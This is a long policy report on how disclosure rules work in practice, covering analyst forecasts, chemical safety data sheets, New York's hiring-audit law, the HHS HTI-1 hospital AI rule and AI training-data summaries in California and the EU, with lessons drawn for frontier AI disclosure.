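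The study matched 2,158 companies whose filings went online with 2,158 similar companies whose filings were not yet online. Once a company's filings were online, the average overestimate in analysts' forecasts of its next quarterly earnings fell by about half. The average size of the errors, in either direction, fell by about a quarter. Individual analysts also became less optimistic about the same company, so the change was not just due to optimistic analysts leaving.

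Chang and colleagues conclude that analysts became more careful because clients could now check them. Better information for the analysts themselves is a less likely explanation, since those at large brokerages, which probably already paid for data services, changed their forecasts at least as much as those at small ones. The companies' profits and accounting practices did not change measurably. Forecasts changed most among analysts with the most reason to exaggerate, such as those whose employers did business with the company, and among those who served individual investors, for whom the filings had been hardest to get.

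Analysts' forecasts became more sober, but their recommendations to buy or sell became more favourable. Recommendations for about one company in ten moved up a grade, for example from "hold" to "buy", relative to the comparison group. The researchers suggest that analysts who still wanted to please managers moved their flattery from forecasts to recommendations, where it was harder to detect. A recommendation is largely a matter of opinion, so it can't be proved wrong within months the way an earnings forecast can.

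The number of analysts following a company also fell by about 7%, perhaps because free filings made their work less valuable. Another study of the same reform found an increase, but its sample included more large companies. Chang and colleagues studied mostly smaller companies, where analysts have more room to exaggerate, so the effects on a typical listed company may be weaker.

This kind of check could apply to firms that evaluate or rate AI models. If developers had to publish detailed test results, customers could compare them with an evaluator's verdict. Even if few customers did, the evaluator might take more care. It might also make its verdicts too general for any test result to contradict.

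### When language models do the reading

Language models can reduce the work of processing disclosures much further than tags did, because they can read ordinary text without companies first agreeing on a dictionary of tags. The studies of loan files, tags and online filings all use data from before such models were widely available, so they are only indirect evidence of what the models will change.

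Language models could make long documents useful to more people. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued that a disclosure short enough to read usually leaves out what matters. A reader with a language model can ask a specific question about a long document, such as whether any of forty suppliers has changed how it values its inventory. Early users of XBRL had to build or adapt software for this. A small firm can now do it without programmers, so some of the readers who gained little from tagging may gain more from language models. They still need to know which questions to ask and when to doubt an answer.

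Language models make long documents easier to read, but they can't recover information that a document leaves out. An investor who used one to read every page of the 2015 car-loan prospectus still couldn't learn how many borrowers had both a low credit score and a large loan. An AI safety report that gives only an average score across many tests has the same defect. A customer would need the individual results to see whether a model's failures are scattered or concentrated in one dangerous area.

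Making disclosures easier to read also doesn't solve the problem of false statements unless readers can check them against something else. Investors can compare loan records with later defaults, and clients can compare forecasts with actual earnings, usually within months. A developer's estimate of a catastrophic risk is harder to check because catastrophes are rare, and a long period without one is weak evidence that the estimate was right.

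## Chemical safety data sheets for downstream users

A safety data sheet is a document in which a chemical's maker describes its hazards and how to handle it. A firm that buys a hazardous chemical has to pass this information on to its workers and, if it mixes the chemical into a product, to its own customers, whereas an investor who reads a loan file can act on it without telling anyone else. *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace*, a report by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), puts the number of hazardous products at about 650,000, in more than three million workplaces.

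### What a supplier must send

In the United States, the duty to supply safety data sheets comes from the Hazard Communication Standard, which began with chemical manufacturers in 1983. In the current version, OSHA (2024) requires manufacturers and importers to classify each chemical's hazards and supply a sheet with or before the first shipment. These companies must consider the available scientific evidence but need not test the chemical. Employers must keep the sheets accessible to workers on every shift and train workers to use them.

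In the European Union, the duty to provide safety data sheets comes from REACH, the main chemicals regulation. For some substances, the supplier must add exposure scenarios, which describe the conditions for safe use. Downstream users, the firms that use the chemical in their own work, need the sheet to check whether it covers their use. European law also requires employers to assess chemical risks at work, which gives them a legal reason to read the sheets, much as pension law gives American employers a reason to read fee disclosures.

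The early American rule specified what information a safety data sheet had to contain but largely let manufacturers choose the language and format, as GAO noted in 1991. In 2012 OSHA adopted the United Nations format of sixteen sections in a fixed order, which Europe also uses.

| Sections | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Product and supplier; hazards; ingredients |
| 4–6 | First aid; firefighting; spills and leaks |
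| 7–8 | Handling and storage; exposure limits and protective equipment |
| 9–11 | Physical and chemical properties; stability and reactivity; toxicology |
| 12–15 | Ecology; disposal; transport; other regulations |
| 16 | Other information, including the date of the last revision |

A nurse who needs first-aid advice can turn to section 4 whichever company wrote the sheet. American manufacturers must mark any subheading for which they find no information, so readers can tell a gap in knowledge from an oversight. But a fixed order does not make a sheet machine-readable. *Beryllium10*, a paper about a software tool for laboratories, reports that every vendor uses its own layout, so collecting the safety advice for several chemicals is slow.

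### How an omission spreads through mixtures

A firm that mixes purchased chemicals and sells the result must itself disclose the mixture's hazards. It looks up each ingredient's hazards, works out the ingredient's share of the product, and applies rules to determine which hazards apply to the mixture. For example, American rules generally treat a mixture as carcinogenic if at least 0.1% of it is a carcinogen. The firm then writes a new safety data sheet and label. OSHA lets it rely on its suppliers' sheets unless it knows, or with reasonable diligence should know, that they contain errors or omissions. A firm that builds on another developer's AI model similarly depends on upstream documentation.

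Suppose a solvent can cause cancer but its maker's safety data sheet warns only of irritation. This example is invented, but Safety+Health describes a real sheet with the same fault, for vinyl chloride, a known human carcinogen.

1. A paint company buys the solvent and makes a paint remover that contains 5% of it. The solvent's sheet gives no cancer warning, so the company classifies the remover only as an irritant.
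2. The company's own sheet and label repeat the omission. Section 8 recommends gloves and goggles but no protection against breathing the vapour.
3. A distributor forwards the sheet unchanged.
4. A furniture workshop relies on the sheet for its risk assessment, and sees no need to improve its ventilation or look for a different remover.

If the solvent maker has 20 customers like this, and each makes five products that each go to 100 workplaces, one omission produces 100 faulty sheets and affects up to 10,000 workplaces. The sheets would still pass an inspection that checked only for compliance if they had all sixteen sections, arrived on time and agreed with the supplier's information.

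Corrections spread more slowly than the original error. An American maker that learns of a significant hazard has three months to update its sheet, and sends the new version with the next shipment. The paint company then has three months to update its own. A workshop that bought one large drum and never reorders may never hear about the change. European suppliers must send important updates to everyone they supplied in the previous 12 months. But inspectors found that about 19% had no routine for doing so, according to officials on a podcast from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

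The paint company would probably be at fault if the solvent were as notorious as vinyl chloride, because a quick search would reveal the danger. It could more easily defend itself if the hazard were obscure, which is when customers depend most on the maker.

Some evidence suggests that companies copy errors in this way. ECHA's *Report on Improvement of Quality of SDS* (2019) describes safety assessments that lacked clear advice on controlling risks. In most cases, companies had copied the same weaknesses into the sheets they sent to customers. Makers of nanomaterials, whose tiny particles can behave differently from the same substance in bulk, often base their sheets on the bulk form. *NanoSafe III* cites an evaluation of 67 nanomaterial sheets that rated 36% unreliable and another 36% only partly reliable. Neither source measures how far a typical error spreads down the supply chain.

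### How many sheets are wrong

Nicol and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets*, searched the peer-reviewed research and found 24 relevant studies spanning more than 15 years. Most of those that examined accuracy found sheets that omitted some of the product's chemicals. Some of the omitted chemicals were known to cause cancer or serious allergies. An expert review in a 1997 study for OSHA, quoted on the reference site ILPI, found only 11% of sheets accurate on all four topics it checked: health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits.

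In the largest recent check, in 2023, inspectors in 28 European countries examined more than 2,500 sheets and found 35% of them non-compliant. The table combines figures from ECHA's podcast and Textination's *ECHA* (2024), a reprint of the agency's press release.

| Fault | Share of cases checked |
|---|---|
| Supplier did not provide the sheet | 4% |
| Wrong language for the country | 5% |
| Required sections or subsections missing | 13% |
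| Exposure scenarios missing where required | 18% |
| Some content incorrect or implausible | 27% |
| Information on hormone disruption missing where required | 48% |
| Information on nanoscale forms missing where required | 67% |

Suppliers were good at delivering data sheets in the right format but much worse at getting the content right. The last two items became compulsory only in 2023, so inexperience may explain some of those gaps. It cannot explain the wrong hazard classifications, faulty ingredient lists and missing advice on protective equipment, because inspectors had been finding these for decades.

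The head of the inspectors' working group suggested that a third of workers may be unable to use their chemicals safely as a result. The figures don't establish this, because a sheet could fail for lacking a product code as well as for lacking a cancer warning. The 2019 report is more informative about serious faults, though it covers only 197 sheets, which may not be representative. Inspectors found problems with the product's hazard classification in 34% of the sheets where they checked it. A wrong classification in section 2 also leads to a wrong label, so a worker who never opens the sheet may still be misinformed.

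Compliance seems to have improved. Similar European projects found 48% of sheets non-compliant about 20 years earlier and 52% in 2011–12, though ECHA's officials warned that the projects checked different things under changing rules. The 52% may be a share of companies rather than sheets, because ECHA's *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance* gives it as the share of companies with a deficient sheet. But according to the 2019 report, about half of the 4,500 sheets in the 2011–12 project had defects, so the comparison is probably roughly right.

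In the United States, BlueGreen Alliance, a partnership of unions and environmental groups, analysed more than 650 sheets for missing warnings in 2022 with the software company Clearya. Of 512 sheets for products containing a carcinogen, 15% had no cancer warning in the hazard section. Of 372 sheets for products containing a chemical that harms fertility or unborn children, 21% did not warn of it. The group published the analysis to rebut the chemical industry's argument that OSHA's rules already protect workers enough, and called the results preliminary. But BlueGreen Alliance's *The Study* explains that the analysis used 100 chemicals whose hazards at least three official bodies agreed on, so few of the omissions can be matters of scientific dispute. Because the percentages cover products with well-known hazards, they are weak evidence about sheets in general.

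Even an accurate sheet can mislead. *Lies of Omission in Safety Data Sheets* (Nichols, Scholtz and Horsch, 2025), written by employees of the large chemical maker Dow, warns that the sheet for a chemical that can explode may not mention the danger. One reason is that readers misunderstand what "explosive" means as a hazard category. The paper advises users to assess such hazards by other methods too.

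Most suppliers with faulty sheets face little more than a request to correct them. In an earlier European project on exposure scenarios, 69% of the 665 enforcement measures were verbal or written advice and 4% were fines, according to ECHA's *Enforcement project calls for improved safety information to protect workers*. Customers could also put pressure on suppliers. On ECHA's podcast, Marko Sušnik of SMEunited, a European association of small businesses, said buyers should treat a chemical with a bad sheet as a broken product and complain to the supplier. But buyers have to notice the fault first, and small workshops may struggle to do so because they seldom employ a toxicologist.

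### What a company may keep secret

OSHA's standard lets a chemical company withhold an ingredient's identity and exact concentration from section 3 of the sheet if it can support the claim that these are trade secrets. The sheet must say that information has been withheld and must still describe the ingredient's properties and effects. The 2024 revision requires a company that withholds an exact concentration to give the narrowest of 13 prescribed ranges that fits. For example, an ingredient that makes up 22% of a product would appear as 10% to 30%. Makers of mixtures have until November 2027 to comply.

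People with a particular need can get more than the sheet contains:

- **In a medical emergency**, a doctor or other licensed professional who needs the information to treat a patient must receive it immediately. The company can ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement only afterwards.
- **At other times**, health professionals who look after exposed workers can request it in writing. They include toxicologists and industrial hygienists, the specialists who measure and control workplace exposures. Workers and their representatives can ask too. The request must explain the health need, such as choosing protective equipment, and why information about the chemical's effects would not be enough. The person asking must also sign a confidentiality agreement.
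- **OSHA itself** can obtain anything the standard requires a company to make available, whether or not it is a trade secret.

A company that refuses a written request for an ingredient's identity must give its reasons within 30 days, with evidence that the identity is secret. The person who asked can then take the refusal to OSHA. Even if the identity is a genuine secret, OSHA can penalise the company for withholding it from someone who has a legitimate health need and can keep it confidential. The rules don't require companies to disclose secret manufacturing processes.

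In Europe, companies give poison centres the composition of hazardous mixtures for use in emergencies, and a code on the product lets the centre look up the right composition. This system fails if the doctor cannot find the code or the telephone number. In the 2023 inspections, a missing code was among the most frequent faults in section 1 of the data sheets, and in the 2019 sample, 43% of sheets had a missing or inadequate emergency number.

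AI developers also have technical details they want to keep from competitors. The chemical rules show that a law can protect such secrets without hiding them from everyone, and can require companies to mark in the public document where they have withheld information.

### Whether readers understand the sheets and act on them

Nicol and colleagues found that complex language and poor presentation were associated with low comprehension among workers, and that many workers did not use the sheets. In the 1997 study, literate workers understood about 60% of the safety information on average. The sixteen-section format seems to have helped. OSHA's explanation of its 2024 rule, reprinted in the North Carolina Department of Labor's *Hazard Communication Standard* (2025), cites two studies that found better comprehension after the format was adopted, but also many others that found that sheets still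 lacked vital information.

Regulators keep adding items to safety data sheets, and ECHA officials accept that the sheets have become more complex. The officials advise suppliers to include only what matters for each customer's uses. That would make the sheets easier to read, but a supplier with hundreds of customers would have to know how each one uses its chemicals.

GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1992), which surveyed about 2,000 American employers, provides the best evidence on what employers did with the sheets. Almost 30% of employers that appeared to comply with the standard said they had replaced a hazardous chemical with a less hazardous one because of information on a sheet. More than half reported a great improvement in managers' awareness of hazards. These effects are large for a technical document and suggest that managers used the sheets even where workers struggled with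 them. But employers reported the effects themselves, there was no comparison group, and GAO had previously found that 52% of employers did not meet the standard's key requirements. The survey also predates the sixteen-section format by two decades.

GAO did not check whether the replacements were safer. A manager who compares two solvents may choose the one whose maker left out the cancer warning. Inaccurate sheets can therefore reduce an honest supplier's sales and lead employers to replace a known hazard with an undisclosed one.

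Evidence on injuries is weaker still. About 17% of the employers in GAO's survey believed the standard had reduced workplace injuries and illnesses, 1% thought it had increased them, and most saw no effect. Employers might notice fewer burns, but they could hardly detect a change in cancers that take decades to develop. The studies that Nicol and colleagues reviewed dealt with accuracy, use and comprehension, and little research goes beyond those topics. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall*, a later survey, found fewer than ten studies of whether people remember hazard information. OSHA expected its 2024 revision to bring modest improvements in workers' health but could not estimate their size.

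## Disclosure rules for hiring software and hospital AI

Two early American disclosure rules for AI placed the duty at opposite ends of the supply chain. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a bias audit of their hiring software, which they often buy from specialist firms. A federal health rule known as HTI-1 required developers of medical-record software to tell hospitals how its predictive tools worked and how well they performed. Both rules cover much narrower tools than frontier models, but they took effect before any frontier AI law and so have a longer record.

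### What a bias audit measures

Since 5 July 2023, an employer in New York City may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool.

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as the rate at which the tool selects people in one race or gender category, divided by the rate for the category it selects most often. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median.

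| Category | Candidates | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 90 | 22.5% | 0.75 |

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so this employer could publish its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers, and employers don't have to publish one for age or disability.

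The ratio also depends heavily on which data auditors use. They normally use records of real candidates, which may come from other employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers pool their records. At one of them, the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. At the other nine combined, it selects 270 of 900 men and 270 of 900 women, a ratio of 1. The pooled selection rates are 31% and 29%, so all ten employers could publish a ratio of 0.94, including the one where men are twice as likely to be selected.

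Impact ratios are also unstable for small groups. If the tool selects 30% of the largest ethnic group and 2 of 10 candidates from a smaller one, the smaller group's ratio is 0.67, but one more selection would raise it to 1. The city's rules let auditors exclude a group from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still justify the exclusion and give the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

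*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an employer may have thousands of past candidates but no record of their race or gender, in which case the auditor may have to use synthetic data. The paper adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two employers' ratios may therefore not be comparable even though both follow the same formula. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing firm, reached similar conclusions in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) after analysing audits conducted under the law. They list data quality and the impact ratio itself among the matters that other cities should consider before copying New York.

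### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early check of the law. Its 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). They also found that the documents were of limited use to ordinary job seekers because they were hard to find and understand. Another count, cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

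These numbers don't establish that most employers broke the law, because an employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to publish. If only 25 of the 391 employers used one, 18 audits would mean that 72% had complied. If 250 did, the compliance rate would be 7%. The investigators could count the audits but couldn't tell how many the law required. They called this problem "null compliance": a missing document may mean that the employer broke the law, that it uses no such software, or that it uses some and has decided that the law does not apply.

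Employers have a lot of discretion over that last decision. The law covers a tool only if its output substantially assists or replaces a human decision, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* explains. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

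Two employers might buy the same program for ranking CVs. The first automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60, so it needs an audit. The second tells its recruiters to give the score no more weight than experience or education, and concludes that it doesn't need one. But if the second employer receives 2,000 applications and its recruiters open only the 100 with the highest scores, the program has in practice rejected the other 1,900. Whether the law applies depends on how recruiters use the score, which an outsider cannot see and the employer may not have checked.

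Employers have an incentive to decide that the law does not apply to them. An audit costs money and may produce an embarrassing result that a rejected candidate's lawyer can use. An employer that publishes nothing avoids both problems and faces a penalty only if the city investigates and concludes that the law does apply.

This may also explain why nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Employers with bad results could have chosen not to publish them. Or perhaps most hiring tools are reasonably even-handed, or employers fixed or dropped the others, which would be a discloser effect. The published audits alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, just as death rates among patients who had surgery could not show what happened to the patients whom surgeons turned away.

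### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one.

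The word "potential" matters because the Comptroller's staff were also unsure which tools the law covers. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the department missed problems that another reader could see. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department did little to look for violations on its own initiative. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

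Relying on complaints works badly for this law in particular. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had the most trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Job applicants were then often unaware that a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain.

A small change to New York's law could make it easier to tell why an employer has disclosed nothing. The European Central Bank requires banks to enter a code explaining any field they leave blank in their loan reports. New York could require every large employer to state whether it uses software to screen candidates and, if it considers the software exempt, why. The statement could be false, but investigators would have a claim to check, and a false statement is easier to punish than a missing web page.

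Frontier AI laws leave less room for this kind of discretion where they define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. A developer knows roughly how much computing it used, and that amount does not depend on how customers later use the model. But outsiders may still have to rely on the developer's own figure, so a missing report from a developer near the threshold would be as ambiguous as a missing audit in New York.

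### The facts hospitals could see

Hospitals use predictive tools to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or is likely to be readmitted soon after discharge. Many of these tools are built into the software that holds patients' records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies such software. Hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects how much they are paid. HHS (2023) said that certified products supported care at more than 96% of American hospitals.

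HTI-1 used this leverage. Developers did not have to include predictive tools in their certified software, but if they did, they had to give users a set of facts called source attributes, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. The duty has applied since January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) and HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describe the 31 facts, which include:

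- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- what it predicts, which patients it is meant for, and which uses are out of scope
- its known risks and limits
- the data used to train and test it, and whether it uses details such as a patient's race or social circumstances
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

A children's hospital could learn from these facts that the developer of a sepsis alert had trained it only on adults. A hospital could also learn whether anyone had tested the alert on patients outside the place where the developer built it. Hospitals could edit the information too, to record what they learned about a tool themselves.

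Developers had to write the facts in plain language but could put them on the screen, behind further clicks, or on a linked page. The doctors in Philadelphia saw a laboratory fee whenever they placed an order, whereas a doctor who received a sepsis alert might have had to look for the facts about it. ONC seems to have expected that clinicians would need prompting, since its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urges them to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

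The rule had a gap for tools that hospitals bought from companies other than their record supplier. A hospital choosing between its record supplier's sepsis alert and a start-up's might have had 31 facts about the first and only a sales brochure about the second. ONC had proposed that record software clearly indicate when another company's facts were unavailable, but dropped the idea, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. American chemical makers, though, must mark any part of a safety data sheet for which they found no information.

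### Whether hospitals test the tools themselves

A developer's figures may not hold at another hospital, where patients differ and staff record information differently. Hospitals can check by running the tool on their own patients' records. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports how many do so, based on a 2023 national survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the developer of their record software. Among hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

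Richer hospitals, members of larger hospital groups and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to run such tests. So the hospitals that depended most on a developer's information were often the least able to check it. But the survey came before HTI-1 took effect, so it shows a need for the disclosures without measuring their effect. Good disclosures might also lead a hospital to test less, if it decides that the developer has already done the testing.

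Nobody appears to have published data on how often hospital staff opened the facts, though some institutions seem to have planned to use them. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to managing AI at academic medical centres, makes the facts a required item on its checklist for new clinical tools. It also claims that the rule led several major centres to adopt a standard format for documenting the tools they build themselves. If so, the rule affected hospitals as writers of disclosures as well as readers. The checklist does not show how many hospitals followed it or turned down a tool as a result.

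### Why the requirement is ending

ONC proposed to abolish the source attributes in December 2025, less than a year after they came into use. In the proposal (Federal Register, 2025), it wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. It also reported no evidence that the rule had led hospitals to remove a poor algorithm or test one locally. In 2023 it had estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now said that such benefits were not appearing.

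Developers of certified software had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. They also objected that other technology companies sold similar tools without the same duties, and ONC accepted that it lacked the power to impose those duties on all of them. Politics also played a part, as the proposal cites an order by President Trump to review rules connected with the previous administration's AI policy.

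A lack of evidence that people read the source attributes is weak evidence that they did not, especially when nobody has counted. Counting was probably feasible, since the same proposal cites developers' own data to show that clinicians used a different feature, which combines a patient's records from several sources. Those data include 66 million medications reconciled by customers of one company. No comparable figures were available for the source attributes. A hospital may also buy a major tool only once in several years, so a rule meant to improve purchasing could hardly show much effect in its first eleven months.

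ONC's argument is stronger for clinicians than for the people who choose software. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that ONC received more than 6,400 comments on its wider proposal, and that the American Hospital Association asked it to keep the requirements for predictive tools. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the facts. Some argued that the information was really for hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams, who might need it only once for each tool. If so, few people would read it even if the disclosure worked well.

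ONC removed the source attributes requirement anyway, although after the comments it abolished only 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. The final rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. That duty might have improved the tools even if no hospital read the disclosed facts.

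Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Large hospitals may get it, but small rural ones have less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that commenters feared developers would charge extra for features they previously had to include. It adds that ONC expects developers to invest their savings in new technology, so hospitals should not expect lower prices. ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but has not committed to new disclosure duties.

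### Who knew, who had the duty and who could act

The two rules failed to connect information with decisions at different points.

| | Local Law 144 | HTI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew most about the tool | The software firm; the employer knew how its recruiters used it | The software developer |
| Who had to disclose | The employer | The software developer |
| Who was meant to read it | Job candidates and the public | Hospital staff |
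| Who could act on it | The employer, mainly | The hospital |

In New York, job applicants can do little with the information employers must disclose. A woman who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 for women can apply elsewhere, if she can afford to, but the employer need not offer her another way to be considered. The employer can change or replace the tool. It also has to commission the audit, so it learns the result even if nobody visits its website. A discloser effect is therefore more plausible than a recipient effect. But the employer also decides, at least at first, whether the law applies to it, so it can skip the audit and avoid learning the result.

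HTI-1 was better designed in this respect. The developer had the information and the duty to disclose it, and a hospital could refuse a tool, test it or switch it off. But hospitals largely lacked an obligation to review what was disclosed, like the one American employers have to review retirement plan fees. The closest equivalent is a federal rule against discrimination in tools that support decisions about patients, and ONC promoted the source attributes as an aid to complying with it. The rule gives a hospital a reason to ask about bias but much less reason to ask whether a sepsis alert misses half the cases.

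A customer that keeps its own records can learn things that a developer's description would leave out. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, records released after a lawsuit show that Medicare's agency sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. A hospital or company that uses a frontier model could similarly log how often its staff overrule the model, and compare that with what it expected from the developer's report.

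Records of who reads the disclosures also matter. Researchers had some evidence from download logs that investors obtained loan files before buying American car-loan bonds. The hospitals that valued the source attributes had no such figures to show ONC. A legislature that wants an AI disclosure law to survive its first review could require developers or regulators to record from the start who opens the documents.

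## Training data summaries in California and the European Union

Developers train AI models on huge collections of text, images and other material, much of it copied from the web. The European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of this training data since August 2025, and California has required the same of generative AI developers since January 2026. Unlike the rules for hiring software and hospital tools, these laws apply directly to the companies that build frontier models. Supporters expected the summaries to help customers choose between products, help individuals protect their personal data, and let writers and artists find out whether a developer had used their work.

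California lets developers write the summary in any form, while the EU requires them to fill in a template. OpenAI has published summaries under both rules, so readers can compare the two formats directly.

### A list of topics and a form

California's law is known as AB 2013. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), it covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state. It applies to free products as well as paid ones, and to systems released since January 2022. The only exemptions are for some security, aviation and defence systems. Developers must post a "high-level summary" on their own websites, covering twelve topics:

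1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which a general range is enough
4. the types of data points
5. whether any of the data are under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers
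9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. when the data were collected
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real data

Half of these topics begin with "whether", so a developer can largely answer them with a yes or no. An earlier draft of the bill was stricter. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), industry groups objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets. Legislators then changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and allowed ranges in place of exact numbers.

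The EU's form came out in July 2025 with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which calls it a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes it as a six-page document in three parts. The first identifies the developer and the model and gives the amount of data. The second covers the sources, with separate fields for public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, data from users, synthetic data and anything else. In the third, the developer explains how it respects copyright owners' opt-outs and removes illegal content.

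### How open developers were beforehand

Training data was among the things developers disclosed least before these laws took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were least open about training data, the computing used for training, how people use the models and the models' effect on the economy. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Such overlap may inflate a model's score because the model has already seen the questions.

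The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The drop in 2025 may not mean that developers became much more secretive, because the researchers also rewrote many of the indicators, graded a different set of companies and changed how they gathered information. Every company submitted a report in 2024, but several did not in 2025, and the researchers had to collect the facts about six companies themselves.

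New indicators alone can lower a company's score. For example, a hypothetical company meets 58 of 100 indicators. The next year, the researchers keep 60 indicators, of which the company meets 40, and replace the other 40, of which it had met 18. If it meets only 8 of the replacements, its score falls to 48 even though it has withdrawn nothing.

Comparing each company with its own earlier score removes the effect of changes in which companies were included. Scores fell by 2 points at Amazon, 5 at Anthropic, 6 at Google, 14 at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. The new indicators could easily account for the small falls. For some companies, including Mistral, the researchers had to gather the information themselves, which may also have lowered Mistral's score. The best evidence of a real decline in openness comes from facts that a company has stopped publishing. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed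 the computing, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2025 scores are therefore better evidence of which topics were opaque than of how much openness had declined. They could also be a baseline for judging the new laws, provided later editions keep the same indicators.

The 2024 increase shows that a voluntary rating can lead companies to disclose information. When the researchers asked for reports that year, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

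### What developers posted

OpenAI's first response to AB 2013 was a few short paragraphs covering all its systems. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists "publicly available data", data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI adds that the data "may be protected by copyright" and may include personal information. Google also posted one brief statement, for services ranging from advertising and search to YouTube and Gemini. Shen and colleagues quote Google's admission that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". They found Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three, because the company tried to cover every required topic and partly explained how it acquires and processes data. But they judged none of the three specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal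 data.

Other developers chose different layouts. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) numbers its answers to match the statute, whereas QuillBot's *AI Models and Training Data* is a question-and-answer help page. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected many developers to model their summaries on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If they did, the vagueness of the first summaries may have spread much as errors in chemical safety data sheets do.

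OpenAI's California summary changed little during the year. The passages that Shen and colleagues quoted in January were unchanged in August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but at the end of November *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) still described a single summary for all the company's systems. AB 2013 requires documentation before each new release or substantial modification, but a summary this general seldom needs to change.

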